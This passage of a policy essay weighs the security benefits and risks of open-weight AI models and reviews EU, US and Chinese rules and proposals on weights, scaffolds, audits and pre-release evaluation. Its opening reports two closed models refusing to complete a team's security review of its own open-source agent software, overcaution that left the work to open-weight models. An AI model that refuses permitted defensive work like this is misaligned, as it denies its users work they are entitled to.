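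In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) describes a less urgent example. His team wanted to check its own open-source agent software, OpenWorker, for security flaws. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused to complete the review, although GPT-5.6 Sol first mapped out possible lines of attack. The team completed it with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, running in OpenWorker. Ng doesn't say how many flaws they found, so his account shows that these models would do the review, but not how well they did it.

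In both cases, the benefit came from having access to a model, since the closed models were probably at least as capable. Their developers could provide some of that access without publishing the weights, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview. But a company responding to an intrusion may not have time to apply for special access, and a small organisation may not get it. A downloaded model is available immediately, and the company can keep the investigation's data on its own machines.

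More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a broader version of this argument in a July letter. CBS News reports that the companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" from open-weight models but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can also stop millions more.

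Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this benefit overstated. He argues that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

Delangue's argument fits widely used programs, where one repair can protect everyone who installs it. But finding flaws faster is of limited use if people cannot check and repair them equally fast, which supports Papadatos. By late May, outside firms had reviewed less than a tenth of the possible flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, and Ng was promoting his own open-source software.

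The Hugging Face case is good evidence that open-weight models can help in an emergency, but it can't establish whether their total benefit exceeds their total harm. It is also weak evidence about the value of releasing a more capable model now, because GLM-5.2 is already public and will remain available. A fair assessment would compare a new release's marginal risk with its marginal benefit, including how much better defenders would do with the new model than with the ones they already have.

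### How current rules treat weights and scaffolds

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Developers that sign it and provide models with systemic risk commit to adopting a safety and security framework for managing that risk. Their tests should reflect the tools and elicitation that realistic misusers could use, so the code takes scaffolds into account and comes close to assessing whole systems. However, the commitments apply only to the developer and cannot bind a stranger who later builds a better scaffold around downloaded weights.

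In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration completed a voluntary framework for these reviews in August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not confirm the exemption.

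An open-weight model that is months behind today's frontier may match a model that seemed dangerous enough to restrict earlier in the year. This weakens the case for an exemption, which would make some sense if open-weight models were always well behind the closed models under review. Publication also cannot be undone, which is a reason to review open-weight models more carefully before release. Including them in the framework would have had limited effect, though, because it is voluntary and most of the leading open-weight models come from China.

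A second US arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, is a one-page voluntary agreement. Six companies promise internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The controls include monitoring models during training and deployment for risks in areas such as computer security and biology. A company can monitor its own service this way, but not copies of its open-weight models that others run privately.

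The six signatories of the AI accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed in December to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. The accord could improve the checks before signatories release open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but none of the developers of the five leading open-weight families signed it.

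China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in security or biology, Graham Webster of Stanford University tells The Next Web. The Next Web also reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so DeepSeek's policy is a notable change for a leading Chinese developer.

In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a policy think tank, proposes that US developers publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. In return, developers would receive protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. The institute acknowledges that few models may be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. A fixed schedule could also pressure evaluators to finish before they had tested the models with good scaffolds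 and enough attempts.

Few developers have met the standards that researchers propose for testing open-weight models. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that existing evaluation practices, which mostly assume a closed model, miss risks specific to open weights. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four of the proposed approaches they checked, and most met none.
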